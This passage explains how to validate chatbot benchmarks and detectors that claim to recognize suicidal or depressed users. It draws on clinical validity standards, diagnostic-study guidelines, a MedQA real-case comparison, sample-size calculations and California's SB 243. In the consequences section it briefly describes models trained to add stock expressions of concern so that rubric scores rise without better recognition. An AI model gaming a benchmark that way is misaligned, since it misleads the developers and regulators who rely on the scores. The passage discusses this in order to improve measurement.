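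| Showing a helpline message | The message helps more users than it puts off | Sensitivity, and a comparison of similar users who did and did not see the message |
| Alerting a human | Most alerts justify the intrusion | Positive predictive value in ordinary use |
| Ranking models | Higher-ranked models recognize more real users at risk | Agreement with a ranking based on real users |

In the earlier example of a general chatbot with a million users, a system made 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists net benefit among the suitable ways to evaluate a prediction model. Net benefit is the number of correct flags minus the weighted number of false flags, with the result usually divided by the number of people.

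If the company would accept 100 needless helpline messages to reach one person at risk, the weight is 1/100, and the net benefit is 1,350 − 9,985/100 ≈ 1,250 correct flags. If it would accept only five needless alerts to a human for each correct one, the net benefit with the same system accuracy is 1,350 − 9,985/5 = −647, and the company would do better to send no alerts.

A ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong. If unclear wording lowers every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same. Errors that favor some models are more serious, as when a benchmark takes its labels from one of the models it tests.

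### Five sources of validity evidence

The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current. In June 2024, its publishers appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still asking members to comment on proposed changes.

*Validity* describes five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. Not every claim needs all five, but if a claim rests on several assumptions, strong evidence for one doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. In tests of recognition, each source applies to both the model's judgments about users and the benchmark's scores for models.

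When a model looks for depression, the content of its assessment is the set of signs it treats as evidence. A prompt that describes depression only as sadness leaves out sleep, appetite and concentration. The content of a benchmark is the range of users and situations it includes. Designers of employment tests often observe people at work, list their tasks, ask experts how important and frequent each task is, and then draw test items from the list. A benchmark designer could similarly sample real conversations, record how openly users disclosed distress, how long they had been talking and what they had asked for, and then match those proportions in the test items.

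Alaa and colleagues compared the questions in MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, with clinical notes from a large academic medical center. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its patient descriptions contained far fewer medical concepts than the notes. Exam writers leave out whatever isn't needed to answer the question, whereas a doctor has to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. Short written cases about vulnerable users probably have the same weakness.

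**Response processes.** A student can pass a test of mathematical reasoning by following a memorized procedure, and a model can flag a post because it contains words common on depression forums. Probes and matched pairs of messages can help show what a model is responding to. The same concern applies to graders. A teacher grading an essay's content should ignore the handwriting, and an automated judge should not reward length or a style like its own. Researchers can test for the effect of length by padding a reply with sentences that don't address the danger and seeing whether its grade rises.

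**Internal structure** is how the parts of a test relate to one another. Suppose a model reads a conversation and rates each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. If the nine ratings rise and fall together much more closely than patients' own answers do, they probably all reflect one general impression of distress. For a benchmark, evidence of internal structure should show whether its parts belong in one score. A model that recognizes 95% of suicidal users and 55% of users with violent partners has the same average as a model that recognizes 75% of each, but it misses fewer suicidal users and more users with violent partners. The *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, which covers health questionnaires, stresses evaluating each subscale separately.

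A model's flags for depression should agree with clinical interviews, and agree less with things that merely resemble depression, such as anger or a habit of writing long messages. A concurrent study compares the flags with interviews done at about the same time, while a predictive study compares them with later outcomes. *Validity* describes concurrent evidence as particularly useful for tests that help diagnose a disorder. A claim that the flags predict suicide attempts would need a predictive study.

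For a benchmark, the comparison is between models' scores and how well those models do with real cases. Alaa and colleagues tried this with MedQA. They matched each question to ten real patients whose notes contained the drug or diagnosis that was the question's correct answer, then tested models on both:

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on real cases | Accuracy on real cases matched to questions it got right |
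|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

A perfectly predictive benchmark would have 100% in the last column, but GPT-4 was hardly any more likely to be right about a patient when it had answered a similar exam question correctly. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam accuracy and patient accuracy as modest, but across the seven published pairs it is −0.06. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer on real notes, raises it only to 0.18.

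Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them are now old. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that real patients may differ from the case in an exam question even when the diagnosis is the same. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can check a benchmark against real cases and that a plausible benchmark can fail.

Evidence from one setting can carry over to another when many studies agree. Negeri and colleagues drew on 100 studies that compared the PHQ-9 with interviews. No comparable body of research exists for chatbots, so a company that moves a detection system from a mental health app to a homework helper needs to test it again.

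**Consequences.** A company that claims detecting distress gets more users to seek help needs evidence that it does. Using a test can also have unintended effects, which *Validity* treats as evidence against an interpretation only when they result from a fault in the test. Users might stop confiding in a chatbot because it keeps mistaking their jokes for suicidal thoughts, which would be a fault in the detection. But if they stop because they dislike surveillance, the detection may be accurate, though the company might still decide against using it.

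Benchmarks also affect how developers train models. If developers train models to add stock expressions of concern to every reply because a rubric rewards them, scores will rise even though the models recognize no more vulnerable users than before. Such a rise would be evidence against interpreting the scores as a measure of recognition.

Test developers and test users share responsibility for gathering validity evidence. A benchmark's designers have to support the claims they make for its scores, and a company that uses those scores to decide whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers has to show that they justify that decision.

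### Guidelines for diagnostic studies

*Validity* says little about how to run a diagnostic study. Medical researchers have separate guidelines for this, several of which now cover AI. Some are lists of what a study should report:

- STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the STARD list from 2015.
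- The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) has 27 items for studies of prediction models.
- COSMIN's reporting guideline is for studies of questionnaires that patients fill in. Gagnier, Tavares de Arruda and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIN reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient‑reported outcome measures*, published version 2.0.

Other tools help readers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have distorted its results. PROBAST+AI, which replaced a 2019 version in March 2025, has 16 questions about how researchers developed a prediction model and 18 about how they evaluated it. QUADAS-3, for diagnostic accuracy studies, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers must now describe an ideal study before judging a real one, and judge each accuracy estimate separately.

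A study can follow a reporting checklist and still be weak. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to report whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample, so those who recruited whoever was easiest to find can satisfy the item by saying so. They have to report assessments of algorithmic bias only if they did any. COSMIN's method for judging quality is much stricter. SickKids' *Item 17 Study risk of bias assessment* (2024) quotes a review that applied COSMIN's "worst score counts" rule, under which the overall rating equals the lowest rating on any standard, so a large sample can't make up for a bad reference standard.

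For recognition of vulnerable users, the most important requirements from these guidelines are:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An independent, blinded reference standard | A psychiatrist who knows that the model flagged a user looks harder for depression |
| A short interval between the text and the assessment | The user recovers before the interview |
| A consecutive or random sample of intended users | Researchers compare members of a suicide forum with members of a cooking forum |
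| A threshold set in advance | Researchers choose the cutoff that gives the best result on their data |
| Results by group | A good average hides poor recognition of older men |
| External validation | The system has learned habits peculiar to one app's users |

Blinding requires that the interviewer not know the model's verdict and that the model receive nothing from the interview. PROBAST+AI also includes a question on whether researchers avoided data leakage, in which information from a model's development gets into its evaluation. Leakage is hard to rule out for a language model tested on public forum posts, because its training data may include them.

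STARD-AI also asks researchers to report how severe the cases were and which other conditions the non-cases had. These details matter because it is easier to distinguish suicidal users from happy ones than from grieving ones. Researchers should also say how they treated indeterminate results, which for a chatbot include blank replies and messages that a safety filter blocked. They should publish a table of the model's verdicts against the reference standard so that readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity.

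### How current benchmarks compare

The table below rates five common types of test against these requirements. The ratings reflect typical examples, such as CRADLE Bench for labeled posts, SMHD for self-disclosed diagnoses, VERA-MH and K-Bench for simulated users, DelusionEval for harmful chats, and the study of Ash for audits of real use.

| Requirement | Labeled posts | Self-disclosed diagnoses | Written cases and simulated users | Excerpts from harmful chats | Audit of an app |
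|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical assessment of the person near the time of writing | Absent | Partly met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reference standard independent of any model's verdict | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Absent |
| Consecutive or random sample of intended users | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly met |
| Suitable comparison users who are not at risk | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Absent | Partly met |
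| Rule for a positive result set in advance | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Absent |
| Results by demographic group | Absent | Partly met | Partly met | Absent | Absent |
| External validation | Absent | Partly met | Absent | Absent | Partly met |

The first row has the most serious gap. Only self-disclosed diagnoses refer to any clinical assessment of the writer, often at an unknown date.

The Ash study is the only example with something like a sample of intended users, but it falls short on other standards because a model chose which conversations the psychologists read.

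Under COSMIN's rule, all five types would get the lowest rating as evidence that models recognize vulnerable people. They would rate higher as evidence for narrower claims. For example, CRADLE Bench does not need diagnostic interviews to support the claim that a model can find explicit statements of crisis in forum posts.

A stronger test would pair ordinary chatbot conversations with assessments of the users, as Ernala et al. and Rai et al. did with social media posts.

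### A study that would qualify

Suppose a company wants to claim that its system recognizes adults with current suicidal thoughts from their conversations with its mental health app. Researchers would first publish a protocol that fixes the model version, its instructions and the rule for flagging a user. They would then invite a random sample of the app's users to take part.

Researchers should invite people after the conversation that the system will read, because people who know that their mental health is being studied might write differently. Those who agree share that conversation and, within three days, complete the PHQ-9 and a self-report version of the C-SSRS. A PHQ-9 completed 20 days later would not cover the day of the conversation.

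Clinicians then interview the participants without knowing whether the system flagged them. They use the SCID to diagnose depression and the C-SSRS to record suicidal thoughts. A second clinician should also interview some of the participants so the researchers can report how reliable the reference standard is.

The researchers also need a safety protocol, because they can't wait until the study ends to respond when someone discloses a suicide plan. A separate clinical team should see the questionnaire answers immediately and contact anyone in danger the same day. The team must not tell the interviewers what it knows. The researchers should record each intervention, since talking with a clinician may change how a participant answers in the interview. People who decline or stop responding should still receive crisis resources, and the researchers should report how many people did so, because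 those in the worst condition may be the least likely to take part.

The number of participants depends mainly on how precise the estimate of sensitivity has to be. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d around an expected sensitivity Se, the number of true cases needed is about:

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the number of participants needed who have the condition is n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139. If 2% of users have suicidal thoughts, the study needs 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 participants. If 30% of the people invited complete it, the study needs about 23,000 invitations. Depression is more common. If 10% of users were depressed, 1,390 participants would be enough to estimate sensitivity for depression. On a general chatbot where 0.15% of users were at risk, the study would need nearly 93,000 participants.

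These figures assume that clinicians interview everyone. To save time, they could interview everyone the system flags and a random share of the rest, counting each unflagged case they find several times to represent the people they didn't interview. Suppose the system flags 125 of the 139 people with suicidal thoughts and 5% of the others. It would flag 466 people in total and miss 14 cases among the remaining 6,484.

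If clinicians interview a tenth of those 6,484 people, they will find 1.4 of the 14 missed cases on average. Finding two would imply 20 missed cases and an estimated sensitivity of 125/145, or 86%, and finding three would imply 30 missed cases and a sensitivity of 81%. They have a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of finding none, in which case the study would estimate sensitivity at 100%.

The questionnaires can make the interviews more efficient. Clinicians could interview everyone whom either the system or the questionnaires flag, along with a random share of the others. The last two rows of the table assume that the questionnaires flag 11 of the 14 cases that the system missed, and 15% of people without suicidal thoughts:

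| People interviewed | Interviews | Approximate margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,950 | 5 points |
| All flagged by the system, and a tenth of the rest | 1,114 | 15 points |
| All flagged by the system, and half of the rest | 3,708 | 7 points |
| All flagged by the system or the questionnaires, and a tenth of the rest | 1,997 | 8 points |
| All flagged by the system or the questionnaires, and half of the rest | 4,199 | 5 points |

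Reporting results by group requires even more participants. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample would need 69,500 participants to include 139 cases from that group. Inviting more people from small groups, and adjusting for this in the overall results, would reduce the number needed. For external validation, the researchers would repeat the study with users of another app, keeping the same model and the same rule for what counts as a flag.

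A study of this size can also compare models, but only roughly. Reviewers use *QUADAS-C* to judge studies that compare diagnostic tests, and they check whether every participant received all the tests or was randomly assigned to one. Studies of language models can easily meet the first condition, because researchers can give every model the same conversations. Suppose one model recognizes 125 of the 139 cases and another recognizes 118, with ten cases recognized only by the first and three only by the second. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so even this study could not reliably rank models whose sensitivities are five points apart.

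### Whether these standards suit chatbots

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should validate medical benchmarks before using them to evaluate models. They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results without sharing the records. Benchmarks would then have their own leaderboard, and developers could choose those that predicted performance in hospitals like the ones they serve.

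Some critics of benchmarks say that a fixed benchmark loses relevance as medicine changes. Others want studies of how models affect clinical decisions, or tests with simulated conversations. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers can't install a model in a health system to study its effects, and that a simulation is another constructed test that needs validation.

A developer might object that clinical standards are too slow. Transluce's evaluation covered 77 model variants from a period of just over two years. A study with 6,950 participants could take longer than the tested model stays in use.

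This objection is a strong reason not to repeat the whole study for each model, and researchers don't have to. Most of the work goes into collecting the conversations and assessing the people who wrote them. Once that is done, researchers can run a new model on the stored conversations within days, then compare its flags with the results of the same interviews.

A stored collection of conversations can test how well a new model reads a conversation but not how well the model would have conducted it. Developers could also tune their models to the collection if they tested on it repeatedly. An independent organization could reduce this risk by keeping the conversations private and reporting only scores, much as Alaa and colleagues propose for hospitals. It would have to add new conversations regularly, because users' language and the ways they use chatbots change.

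Shani and Stade regard clinicians' assessments as the gold standard but concede that these are often too expensive for computational research. They suggest an "n+1" approach, in which researchers improve their measurement one step at a time. For instance, a team that relies on self-disclosed diagnoses could obtain clinical assessments for a subsample and report how well the two agree.

Shani and Stade also suggest pooling the recorded diagnostic interviews that many academic clinics already conduct. To protect privacy, clinics could release measurements of patients' language instead of the words themselves. That would work for simple classifiers, but a chatbot has to read the text, so clinics would need to run the tests on their own computers.

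Another objection, that a safety check shouldn't have to meet the standards of a medical test, is partly right. A chatbot that offers someone a helpline number hasn't diagnosed them with an illness. *Validity* says that the evidence a claim needs may depend on the stakes, and that evidence about response processes is often unnecessary when only the result matters.

The PHQ-9 doesn't diagnose anyone, but researchers still test it against diagnostic interviews because its users want to know how many depressed people it misses. Similarly, the claim that a chatbot recognizes vulnerable users is about the users as well as the chatbot's replies, so checking it requires finding out which users are vulnerable. Developers who consider clinical evidence excessive could limit their claims to what their chatbots say in tests.

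### California's requirement for evidence-based methods

California already regulates how companies measure suicidal thoughts. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the law, enacted in October 2025. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service. Companies that offer these chatbots in California must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details online. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

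From July 1, 2027, companies must also submit an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and state how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The same section of the law has one sentence on measurement, which requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation."

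The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". A company might argue that it complies because its system sorts messages into the levels of the C-SSRS. But the evidence for the C-SSRS comes from interviewers who ask people direct questions. It doesn't show that a model can assign the right level to someone who was never asked those questions. Under a stricter reading, the company would need to know its system's error rates against clinical interviews, but the law doesn't state this requirement.

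The annual reports won't show those error rates. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are suicidal, and each sends notices to 1,350 of those 1,500. If the first company's system has a specificity of 99% and the second's has 99.9%, the first company will report about 11,300 notices and the second about 2,350. The whole difference would be false alarms, though readers might think the first company has more suicidal users or protects them better.

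An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers later replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to another California Legislature analysis. The final law lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Courts may therefore have to decide what counts as an evidence-based method.
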